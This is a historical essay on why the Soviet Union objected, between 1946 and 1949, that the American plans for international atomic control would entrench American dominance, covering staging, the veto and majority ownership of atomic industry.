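# Soviet objections that international atomic control would entrench American dominance, 1946–1949

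## The American plans of 1946 and how they were meant to work

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority own or manage the mines and factories used to make them. Until 1949 the Soviet Union objected that the plan would make the American lead permanent. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948), Dmitri Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, said that American atomic policy was "a component part of their concept of world domination" and that the plan for control reflected the same ambition.

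The United States set out its offer in two documents. A board of consultants wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946, and Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented what became known as the Baruch Plan in a speech that June. The two share most of their control arrangements and differ mainly over what should happen to a country that cheats.

### The monopoly and the UN commission

American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, and for the next four years no other country had the weapon. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) lists other parts of the American lead: the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, that made the explosive material, supplies of ore, a broad knowledge of theory, and the people who had learned the work by doing it. Britain and Canada, partners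 in the wartime project, shared some of the theory and the ore but not the plants or the weapons.

The consultants considered it generally agreed that the position would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in less than three and a half. It already had its own project, which it sped up after Hiroshima (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

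On 15 November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers promised to share the science of atomic energy for peaceful purposes but to withhold the industrial know-how until safeguards existed, because much the same know-how could be used to make weapons (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). They also proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, took that proposal to Moscow in December. The Soviets had put atomic energy last on a long agenda, and their readiness to agree surprised him, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Soviets insisted on one change, that the commission answer to the Security Council in matters affecting security.

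The change mattered because of the voting rules in the Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for keeping the peace. In 1946 the Council had eleven members. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China held permanent seats, and the other six members served limited terms. A decision needed seven votes, and any permanent member could defeat a non-procedural proposal by voting against it. This power is the veto, which Soviet speakers preferred to call the unanimity principle. An abstention does not count as a veto. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, has no veto, and in 1946 most of its members were politically closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union.

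The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. The Soviet Union was one of six sponsors of the resolution, as the draft put before the UN General Assembly shows. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) reprints the mandate. The commission was to make proposals on four matters:

- exchanging basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful ends;
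- controlling atomic energy as far as necessary to keep its use peaceful;
- eliminating atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- setting up safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect states that kept the rules against states that broke or evaded them.

The work was to proceed in separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. Both governments had accepted these terms, and each later emphasized the part that suited it. Soviet delegates treated the elimination of weapons as the main task, while Baruch read out the mandate in his opening speech and stressed the safeguards.

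The commission began with twelve members: the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada, which had a seat even when it was not on the Council. The commission's rules let a simple majority decide every question, so the Council's permanent members had no veto there. However, the commission could only make recommendations.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to study what controls and safeguards the United States should seek. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that produced electric power. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied the physics and, by the Department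 of Energy's account, the central idea. The other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The five worked almost full time for seven weeks and finished on 16 March. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) gives 28 March as the publication date. Byrnes said that he was publishing it for discussion and not as policy.

The five consultants, like most people, first considered a system of inspection. States would develop atomic energy as they liked, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors to check that they kept the promise. After studying this system in some detail, the consultants unanimously concluded that it could not provide security.

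Inspection is difficult partly because a reactor that yields heat and power can also yield plutonium for a bomb. Peaceful and military production are the same for much of the process, so an inspector who finds a national reactor in good order has learned little about what its owner will do next year. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from ore to weapon. They would also need to understand the technology as well as the people running it do, since they could hardly search for a type of factory they did not know was possible.

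The consultants gave even more weight to the human problems of inspection. By one estimate, a single nationally run diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors to guard against diversion. The inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted largely of auditing and looking for bad faith. They also thought a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong motive to cheat as well. These were judgements rather than lessons from experience, but they committed the consultants to opposing the kind of plan the Soviet Union would offer three months later, a treaty ban that left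 atomic industry in national hands.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that only an international authority be allowed to mine uranium. A national uranium mine would then be a violation whatever the miners intended. Its discovery would be a warning in itself, a "red light", and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The same would apply to a plutonium reactor or an enrichment plant. The scheme depended on the fact that uranium is the only substance found in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. An authority that controlled both elements would therefore control the raw materials for the whole industry.

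The consultants called an activity "dangerous" if it offered a solution to any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is far removed from building a bomb.

| Activity | Class in the report | Who would carry it out |
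|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium, and to a lesser extent thorium | Dangerous | The authority |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The authority |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Dangerous | The authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The authority |
| Power reactors burning denatured fuel | Safe, if supervised | Nations and companies, under licence |
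| Small research reactors using denatured fuel | Safe | Nations and companies, under licence |
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Nations and companies |

Much of the "safe" half of the table depends on denaturing, which means adding something to uranium-235 or plutonium that spoils it for explosives but leaves it usable as fuel. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the additive with a good deal of skill and a fairly complex plant, and they estimated that turning the fuel diverted from one power reactor into a small number of bombs might take two or three years. Readers of the published report seized on denaturing, and within two weeks Groves had to call his leading scientists together to consider how much protection it gave. By June Baruch was telling the UN that the public had overestimated it. This bears on the Soviet objection because the less protection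 denaturing gave, the more of the industry would have to move from national control to the authority's. Even on the consultants' figures, every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one from a dangerous reactor to make its fuel, so roughly half of the world's atomic power would be an international monopoly.

The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and survey the globe continuously for new deposits, with a standing right to send its geologists back into any region. It would build and operate the reactors and separation plants, including those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and dispose of the electricity they produced as a by-product. It would lease fuel to licensed reactors while retaining ownership, which would give its staff a reason to visit, offer engineering advice and inspect the reactors at the same time. Barnard and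 colleagues foresaw no other systematic inspection except over raw materials. If the authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country concerned to allow access.

The authority was to do its own research and development, because an agency that only policed would soon fall behind the people it was policing. It alone would study atomic explosives. The consultants wanted it to be the best-informed body in the field, so that it could redraw the line between safe and dangerous activities as the science changed.

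Barnard and colleagues did not believe that the authority could defend its plants if a country tried to seize those on its soil, and thought a UN guard could be little more than a token. They relied instead on spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those within its borders, the others could turn to those within theirs and would not start at a disadvantage. They acknowledged that the world was far from that balance in 1946, when all the important plants were in the United States. Other countries, they wrote, had nothing to protect them except America's "own peaceful purposes" or secret atomic projects of their own. A Soviet delegate could have made the same point. Spreading the plants would take years, and the report fixed neither the timetable nor the date on which the United States would stop making bombs.

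### What Baruch changed

Truman asked Baruch to lead the American delegation on 17 March, the day Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes. Baruch was a seventy-five-year-old financier who had served presidents since the First World War. The usual explanation for the choice is that a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Baruch had more standing in Congress than either Acheson or Lilienthal. He was reluctant to present other people's work and feared that the report, which was already public, would constrain him, but after some months of argument he adopted most of it.

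Baruch spoke at the commission's first meeting, on 14 June. His plan, as reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the consultants' proposals for an international authority, a distinction between dangerous and safe activities, licences, and plants spread around the world. He was slightly less strict than the consultants about ownership. He asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and would let the form of control over each mine depend on its geology and economics.

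The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement, according to the Department of Energy's historians, because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought a treaty without penalties would be worth little, so he listed five offences to be punished: possessing or using a bomb; possessing or separating material fit for one; seizing a plant or other property that the authority owned or had licensed; wilfully interfering with the authority's work; and running a dangerous project without its permission. The nations would set the penalties in the treaty, making them as severe as they wished and as quick and certain as they could. He also mentioned trying individuals, as the Nuremberg court was then trying the leaders of Nazi Germany.

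Baruch wanted penalties for violations, which led him to oppose the use of the veto in such cases. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so any of the five could block its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he said, adding that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

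Baruch argued that punishment had to be fast because scattering plants across many countries would shorten the time needed to make a bomb. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but a government that seized one of the authority's plants might need only twelve months, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. That left too little time for a long debate over how to respond. This argument fit awkwardly with the consultants' plan, which relied on the same scattering of plants to keep any one country from gaining by a seizure. The two safeguards were compatible, but a government that distrusted the majority would have to accept more under Baruch's scheme: not only that a seizure would lead its rivals to arm, as under the consultants' scheme, but also, in advance, a penalty that it could not block.

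The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working and the penalties were in place.

### The votes and the dates

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty to prohibit atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Six months of committee work followed, and in December Baruch pressed for a decision. The commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing the main American proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, lists the ten as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands.

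The commission approved the report on 30 December, but later writers disagree about the date, and the Department of Energy's historians put the vote on 31 December. The UN's papers show how the confusion arose. The draft put to the vote is dated 30 December, but the finished report is dated 31 December, the deadline the commission had set itself in November. The chairman's covering letter is also dated 31 December, as the agenda of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) confirms. Kihss timed the vote at 3:27 in the afternoon of 30 December, and a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent at 6:25 that evening, reported that the commission had approved the report "to-day".

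The Soviet Union could not have vetoed the Baruch Plan at this point, as popular accounts often say it did, because the commission decided by majority and no member had a veto. The Soviet veto came eighteen months later, in the Security Council, on 22 June 1948. By then the commission had produced two more reports and declared itself deadlocked, and the United States had asked the Council to approve the commission's work. The Soviet Union defeated the American resolution by voting against it. Philip Jessup, for the United States, said later in the same meeting that the Council had been unable to record its approval "because of the exercise of the veto". Even if the Council had approved, creating the authority would have required a treaty, which the Soviet Union could have declined to sign.

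Later in that meeting, Canada proposed that the Council simply send the three reports to the General Assembly. Its delegate said this was procedural, so no veto applied, and Jessup and the Council's president agreed. Gromyko and Manuilsky insisted that it was substantive. Under the great powers' 1945 San Francisco declaration, a permanent member could veto even the ruling that a question was procedural. Gromyko alluded to the declaration but said he would not go through all that voting again. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948) passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine abstaining.

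The main dates are these:

- 14 June 1946: Baruch presents the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission.
- 19 June 1946: Gromyko presents the Soviet draft treaty.
- 30 December 1946: The commission adopts its first report, ten to none with two abstentions.
- 11 September 1947: Date of the second report, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's index.
- 26 May 1948: The commission's chairman sends the third report, which records the deadlock, to the Security Council.
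- 22 June 1948: The Soviet Union vetoes approval of the reports, and the Council passes them to the General Assembly.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. Wu's date of 23 September is the day on which Truman announced the test.

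## Soviet disclosure before American disarmament

The most practical part of the Soviet objection concerned staging, the order in which disclosure, inspection, the transfer of plants and the destruction of bombs would happen. Under both American documents, every country would open its uranium deposits to the authority near the start, while the United States would give up its bombs near the end, for which neither document gave a date.

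### The order of steps

The Acheson–Lilienthal report at first left out the transition to international control almost entirely. The consultants drafting it feared that a schedule written in Washington would imply distrust of other nations and make the plan look like an American product. Acheson's committee insisted on one. General Groves in particular wanted Americans to see where they would stand if another country broke its word midway. The consultants reluctantly added a final chapter on the transition.

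In that chapter, which the Department of State published with the others, they argued that only the first step was fixed. The authority had to begin by finding the world's uranium and thorium and bringing them under control, because nothing else could work until it had started on this. They thought many different timetables for most of the later steps would work equally well, and that the choice among them would mainly affect whether governments accepted the plan.

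Acheson's committee was more specific in the letter it placed at the front of the report by Barnard and colleagues. It foresaw at least four releases of American information:

1. During the negotiations, the United States would release what delegates and legislators needed in order to judge the proposals.
2. Once governments had created the authority, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge, but not the industrial know-how.
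3. When the authority was ready to run factories, it would receive the know-how for them.
4. When it was ready to take over research on explosives, it would learn how to build the bomb.

Control over physical things would follow a similar order, from ore to factories to explosives. The committee estimated that the first release of information might save up to a year for a country that could build a bomb in five years. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast, but this proved wrong.

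Baruch also put disclosure before disarmament. In the speech that Atomic Archive reproduces, he said one of the international authority's "earliest purposes" should be to obtain complete information on the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would hand over control of its own atomic activities as each stage required. He treated the bombs separately, proposing their disposal only after an "adequate system" of control was in "effective operation". The majority of the UN Atomic Energy Commission later used "disposal" to mean dismantling the bomb and putting its nuclear fuel to peaceful use.

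Some later summaries make the offer sound more gradual than it was. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a plan under which the United States would reduce its stockpile in steps as each stage of control took effect. Baruch's speech did not include these steps, although a treaty could have added them.

The early steps would have placed demands on every member, not only the Soviet Union. The consultants wrote that all members would have to give the authority everything they knew about raw materials, and they thought it might need to keep accounts of the American production plants' operations from its earliest days. The charter might also limit the authority's freedom to move ore between countries at first, so Soviet uranium could have stayed where it was for some years. But the Soviet government would have had to disclose how much uranium it had and give up the right to use it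 as it liked.

### What the texts left open

Acheson's committee said openly that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when the plan was proposed, or even when the international authority began work. The plan required a halt "at some stage", and the American government would decide when, under its constitutional processes and in light of the world situation. Baruch instead proposed that production stop once an "adequate" system of control was in "effective" operation, but he did not define either word. He also said that before a country gave up "any winning weapons" it needed a guarantee against other weapons too, including biological weapons and gas, and perhaps against war itself. A Soviet reader could fairly have wondered whether the United States would keep its bombs until war was abolished.

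Nobody had settled who would declare a stage complete. The consultants suggested that the authority might have to certify its own control of raw materials before it moved on. Baruch wanted the charter either to fix the stages or to set out how to move from one to the next. In December 1946 the majority plan gave the job to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which decided by simple majority.

American officials were themselves unsure what would happen to their country's bombs. On 22 August 1946 Baruch's delegation met the American members of the UN's Military Staff Committee, which advised the Security Council. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, though the public seemed to think it had, which he thought might be dangerous.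 General Ridgway understood the policy to be that the United States would give up its bombs only after all nations had proved their good faith through every stage. John Hancock, one of Baruch's associates, said the United States could not make that decision at its own discretion, so the treaty would have to state the conditions and say who would judge whether they had been met.

General Kenney proposed that the Military Staff Committee judge when to move to the next stage. Because the committee reported to the Security Council, this would in effect have retained the veto. Both the United States and the Soviet Union could have used it to block the next stage, but that power would have been more useful to the United States, which had less reason to want change until its bombs were gone.

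Groves told the meeting that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. If a treaty had come into force at the start of 1947, the process would have ended in 1952 at the earliest, more than two years after the Soviet Union actually tested its first bomb.

### A worked illustration

The table below is an illustrative schedule that follows the order in the committee's letter. Neither government proposed it. It assumes that the Soviet Union keeps the treaty and stops its bomb project when the authority takes control of ore, and that the United States continues making bombs for as long as the texts allowed.

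| Stage | What the United States has revealed or given up | What the Soviet Union has revealed or given up | Where each stands if the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments negotiate | Theory, much of it about peaceful uses | Nothing that the plan requires | The United States has bombs, plants and a growing stockpile. The Soviet Union has its own project, perhaps up to a year further on thanks to the American theory. |
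| The authority opens and surveys ore | Most of its remaining science, data on its own ore, perhaps the accounts of its plants | The size and location of its uranium and thorium deposits, the free use of its ore, its bomb project | The United States still has its bombs and all the large plants. The Soviet Union can restart its project, but late, and with its deposits on other countries' maps. |
| The authority takes over plants and builds new ones | Industrial know-how and the management of Oak Ridge and Hanford, which stay on American soil | Any reactors or separation plants of its own, and access to more of its industrial sites | The United States has its bombs and can seize the plants at home. The Soviet Union can seize any plant that the authority has built on Soviet soil, and might have a bomb in twelve months. |
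| The authority takes over explosives | Bomb design, bomb-making and the stockpile | Nothing further | Neither has bombs, unless one of them has hidden some. American engineers have more experience, and both countries have plants within reach. |

The Soviet position is weakest just after the ore survey, when the Soviet Union has given up a secret and a project and has received mostly scientific knowledge. The Americans are ahead at every stopping point before the last. The consultants wrote that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position" in atomic weapons. They meant to reassure Americans, but the report was on sale for twenty cents, and readers in Moscow could find the Soviet objection in it.

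For the United States, the danger lay in the final stage. If the Soviet Union had concealed a mine and a plant through all the earlier stages, it might be the only country able to arm quickly in secret once the United States had given up its last bomb.

### The ban postponed

According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko argued on 14 February 1947 that the American proposals put off the prohibition of atomic weapons for "an indefinite period of time" by making it wait for a broad system of control. He said that working out such a system would take time even if the talks went smoothly, and that eight months had already passed. Meanwhile, he said, the United States went on producing bombs, and some people wanted it to continue until other countries had accepted its proposals in full. He called this a lever for political pressure. The Soviet Union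 wanted prohibition first, with work on control continuing afterwards.

In the same speech Gromyko called the American monopoly an illusory aim, since no country could keep one indefinitely. American officials agreed. A policy paper printed by the State Department predicted that American preeminence would wane and called for action under American leadership before other nations had atomic weapons. Even so, the plan could prolong the monopoly. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union could end it by building its own bomb, but under the plan other countries would stop trying to build one, and the monopoly would last until others judged the controls adequate.

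In July 1946, Gromyko publicly opposed inspectors on grounds of sovereignty. A member of Truman's cabinet described more bluntly what the Soviet Union stood to lose by letting them in.

### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace (1946), the Secretary of Commerce and vice-president for most of the war, wrote to Truman on 23 July in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*. He urged Truman to negotiate a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" for international control. He called this the most important single question between the United States and the Soviet Union, and he thought the talks were heading for deadlock.

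In the same letter he compared the negotiation to a card game. The Soviet Union held two cards: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, plants in production, long-range bombers and a ring of bases. Yet it was asking Moscow to reveal its "only two cards" at once, and would then decide whether to continue playing. The comparison fits the ore survey well, because the United States already had the bombs and was proposing a survey that, if thorough enough to find a hidden mine, would also give a hostile air force a list of targets.

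The Commerce Department published the letter in mid-September, when a leak seemed likely. According to the summary in *Wallace Again*, a newspaper report from that month, Wallace wanted an accord even though the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it had equal atomic strength. Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September, after Byrnes complained about Wallace's wider criticism of American policy toward Russia.

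Baruch took the letter as an attack on his plan. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* (1946), the two men met but did not reach agreement, and at a press conference on 2 October Baruch called Wallace's account "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace answered that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had caused the impasse. They also disagreed about what had happened at the meeting. The Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* quotes Baruch as saying that Wallace had admitted his errors, blamed them on incomplete information, and then refused to sign a correction that Wallace's own representative had helped to prepare. According to the notes to the telephone message, however, Wallace did not believe he had misread any facts.

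The documents partly support both men. Baruch had never claimed that the United States alone would decide whether the process continued. He had told the commission that the charter should govern the stages, and Hancock said the same to the officers in private. Acheson's committee had reserved for the American government the decision on when to stop making bombs, but it did so in a letter published for discussion before Baruch spoke. Wallace was right that information about ore came early and that no American text gave a date for giving up the bombs. Baruch could have answered much of the charge by publishing a schedule. Hancock told the August meeting that the delegation would probably need specific proposals on stages within three or four weeks, but the Americans never gave the commission a dated schedule.

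### The American case for keeping the bombs until last

The United States was demobilizing quickly in 1946, while the Soviet Union still had large armies in Europe. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research and sat on Acheson's committee, argued that the United States now depended on the bomb as its main source of military power, and that giving up the monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Neither the American plan nor the Soviet draft treaty limited Soviet divisions, so Bush thought destroying the bombs first would weaken only the United States.

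Wallace thought Americans overstated their weakness. In his letter, he cited the $13 billion for the War and Navy Departments and called the United States by far the most powerful nation in the world. But he also argued against officers who favoured attacking Russia before it had atomic bombs, predicting that Soviet troops would respond by promptly occupying all of continental Europe. The Soviet Union therefore had its own deterrent, which the American plan would have left in place at every stage.

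The simpler argument for keeping the bombs was insurance, since a country that has destroyed its bombs cannot use them to deter or punish a country that cheats. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. Baruch asked in October why America alone should disarm as a gesture of good will. According to State Department notes of the August meeting, General Lemnitzer warned that if no international body had bombs, any nation that secretly acquired some would gain a greater advantage. Groves thought it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside one of the larger American industrial plants. If he was right, the Soviet Union could presumably do the same in the Urals, and inspectors would need years before anyone could trust a report that found no violations.

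Even without its stockpile, the United States would still have had engineers who knew how to build a bomb. With one of the international authority's plants on American soil, they might have needed only Baruch's figure of twelve months to do so. Disarmament would have ended the country's ability to retaliate immediately but left it better placed than any other to rearm. Whether a gap of some months was tolerable depended on how many bombs a cheating state could hide, which nobody knew in 1946.

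The Americans at the August meeting had not even agreed that the bombs should be eliminated. Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another of Baruch's associates, doubted that other nations would accept this and suggested that the bombs pass from American trusteeship to a UN force and then be destroyed. General Cabell raised the idea of distributing bomb components among several powers so that none could use them alone. His colleagues objected that any great power could veto the reassembly and that the delay would defeat the purpose of having bombs ready. These were sensible attempts at a hard problem, but the American delegation could not have answered Gromyko's question about when the bombs would be eliminated.

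### More bombs, and two of them at Bikini

The United States kept producing atomic weapons throughout the negotiations. According to figures it later declassified, its stockpile was 9 weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. Some other published counts are higher because they define a weapon differently. The numbers were secret at the time, so Soviet planners had to guess at them.

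The American stockpile figures give some support to both sides. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946, and an American officer could have argued that halting production then would freeze the arsenal at a size too small to deter anyone. Nor did the United States race ahead during the first months of talks. It added about four weapons between 1946 and 1947, and the steep growth came later, when the talks had largely stalled. Still, the lack of a date for ending production turned out to matter a good deal, because by the summer of 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the American stockpile was nearly nineteen times as large as when Baruch spoke.

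The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the American programme in 1947, was unconnected with the UN body of similar name. It said openly that it meant to "maintain and increase" American preeminence in atomic weapons until Congress affirmed that acceptable international agreements existed and that the machinery was in place to let the agency relax this effort. Congress, too, might therefore have to be satisfied.

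In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to study their effects on warships. The first test, on 1 July, came seventeen days after Baruch had offered to give up the weapon. In his letter, Wallace listed the tests alongside continued bomb production, new long-range bombers and the search for distant air bases as actions that must make American talk of peace look like lip service. He asked Truman to imagine the positions reversed, with Russia holding the bomb and air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. The letter is weaker evidence than a Soviet document would be, because it gives an American's reading of how Moscow would react and was written to change American policy. But the tests used two bombs from a stockpile of about nine, which makes them hard to dismiss as a routine experiment.

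### Which complaints a better schedule could have met

Much of the Soviet complaint would apply to any plan that proceeded by stages. Even if the treaty had set 1 January 1950 as the date for disposing of the bombs, the ore survey would still have come first, because no American government would have disarmed without some evidence that others were not arming. The Soviet Union would still have been exposed in the interval, though for a known length of time. If the United States had then refused to disarm, nobody could have forced it to comply. But missing a fixed date would at least have been an open breach, which would have given the Soviet Union a good excuse to resume its own work.

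Other parts of the complaint concerned features specific to this plan, which the consultants' own reasoning shows the Americans could have changed. The consultants' report to the Department of State explained that, once the authority had begun with raw materials, the timing of the later steps would decide whether the plan was acceptable but would not affect whether it worked. The United States could have offered to stop making bombs on the day the treaty took effect. The argument for keeping some bombs as insurance supported making more only if the existing stock was too small. The United States could also have opened its plants to the authority's accountants during the ore survey, an idea already in the consultants' chapter. A treaty could have replaced the word "adequate" with a list of things for inspectors to confirm.

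The Americans had left the schedule open so that governments could negotiate it, and Hancock said in August that the delegation would accommodate other countries on matters it had not yet worked out, as long as the basic principles stood. Soviet diplomats could have tested the offer by asking for dates. Instead the talks stalled over which agreement had to come first. The commission's majority decided that further detail was pointless until everyone accepted the principles of control, while Gromyko would not accept them without knowing when the United States would give up its bombs.

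American interest in breaking that circle was probably weak. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had given up any hope it had in international control. Groves's remarks in August fit that judgement. He wanted the negotiations to show the world that Russia had every chance to understand and accept a fair plan, whether or not anyone expected it to accept. A Soviet refusal, he reasoned, would then bring public support for whatever the United States did next.

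## Ownership of atomic industry by a body with an American majority

Even with a firm date for destroying the American bombs, the authority would still have owned mines and reactors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would have had few allies among the countries running it. Gromyko based his case on this concern when he spoke to the Security Council on 5 March 1947, during its debate on the commission's first report. His speech, which *International Organization* printed that year as *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council (Gromyko)* (1947), is the fullest Soviet statement of the objection.

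Gromyko said that unlimited inspection would become interference in a country's whole economy. He argued that ownership and licensing would turn the authority into a kind of international trust, a combine that controls an industry. Its decisions would be made by a majority "on whose benevolent attitude toward the Soviet Union the Soviet people cannot count". He therefore saw the plan as an American attempt to secure a world monopoly of atomic energy.

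### What an owner can decide

Gromyko said control should be strict and international, and three months later the Soviet Union offered some inspection of its own. But he did not want control to extend into the atomic industry itself.

The limit of the authority's inspection powers was hard to define. A separation plant needs electricity, chemicals, pumps and instruments from ordinary factories, so an inspector looking for a hidden plant has good reason to visit them, particularly if Groves was right that a large factory could conceal one. Under the American text that the majority adopted in December, the authority's powers were to be broad and flexible enough to deal with new discoveries. The treaty was also to define the authority's rights and duties clearly, so calling its powers "unlimited" was an exaggeration, although a treaty that lets inspectors follow the evidence cannot list in advance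 every place they may need to visit.

Ownership would have let the authority decide whether a plant ran and who received its output, whereas an inspector could only report problems. Licensing would also have given the authority some control over the rest of the industry, because "safe" reactors could run only on fuel leased from the authority. A government could not be sure of keeping its peaceful industry outside the authority's control. According to The Spectator's *Two Atomic Plans* (1946), nobody could fully separate safe uses of atomic energy from dangerous ones.

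A magazine article of June 1947 reported some of Gromyko's examples. Gromyko argued that if a country ran its railways on atomic power, the authority could dictate how or whether they ran. If a factory bought electricity from an atomic power station, the authority could demand a change in the factory's ownership and choose its customers. The factory example is far-fetched, because neither American document gave the authority any say over what buyers did with its electricity. The railway example is more reasonable, because the authority would own the power station and could cut off the railways' electricity.

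Gromyko conceded that the control body could, in appropriate cases, take its daily decisions by majority vote. The significance of this concession depended on the body's powers. An inspectorate's daily decisions concern which factories to visit and which accounts to request. An owner also decides how much fuel a reactor receives and when it closes for repairs, and an owner with many plants may come to treat choosing the site of the next one as routine. Under the American plan, which gave the control body ownership, the concession would have given the majority much of the power Gromyko was trying to deny it. He could make the concession only because he was also rejecting ownership by the control body.

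### Counting the votes

The UN Atomic Energy Commission itself is the best evidence for Gromyko's claim about the majority. The table compares its twelve members' views of the rival plans in the summer of 1946 with their votes on the first report that December.

| Member in 1946 | Position in June and early July | Vote on 30 December |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Proposed the Baruch Plan | For |
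| Britain | Approved it in principle | For |
| Canada | Approved it in principle, including the limit on the veto | For |
| France | Supported it in principle and called it generous | For |
| China | Approved it in principle, including the limit on the veto | For |
| Australia | In general agreement with it | For |
| Brazil | Approved it in principle | For |
| Egypt | Approved it in principle, including the limit on the veto | For |
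| Mexico | Approved it in principle, including the limit on the veto | For |
| Netherlands | Thought the American and Soviet plans compatible | For |
| Poland | Gave full support to the Soviet draft | Abstained |
| Soviet Union | Proposed the prohibition convention | Abstained |

Moscow could rely on two of the twelve votes, including its own. It needed seven to carry a proposal, so it had to win over five of the other ten members. It needed four of them even to defeat a proposal by a tie.

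Elections to the Security Council also changed the commission's membership, but did not improve the Soviet position. At the start of 1947, Belgium, Colombia and Syria replaced Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The UN Security Council's record for 25 February lists the new members, with Canada attending. A year later, Soviet Ukraine replaced Poland, so Moscow again had two votes. The commission adopted its second report by ten votes to one, with Poland abstaining, and its third by nine votes to two. The General Assembly approved the main lines of the majority plan on 4 November 1948 by forty votes to six, with four abstentions.

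All this evidence is indirect, because no government had settled who would sit on the authority's governing body. Gromyko was predicting that its membership would resemble the commission's, which was a fair guess. In June 1946 the Carnegie Endowment, a private American foundation, published a draft treaty that proposed nine seats, one for each of the five great powers and four for other states, with decisions by majority vote. With one ally among the four, the Soviet Union would have had two votes out of nine.

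The staff would probably also have been largely American. Baruch wanted the authority to recruit people of proven competence and, as far as possible, from many countries. In 1947 nearly everyone with proven competence in running a large reactor or an enrichment plant was American, and most of the rest were British or Canadian. A Soviet board member would have been reading American engineers' reports on American-run plants.

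Soviet diplomats had also repeatedly lost votes in the summer of 1946 at the Paris Peace Conference, where twenty-one states discussed treaties with Germany's former allies. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, complained of "a game of votes" and wanted recommendations to require a two-thirds majority, but the conference decided against him by fifteen to six. The Security Council was the only UN body where Moscow could veto decisions. According to the cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations, when the commission voted on its first report that December, Gromyko objected that the report did not specifically place atomic control within the Security Council system.

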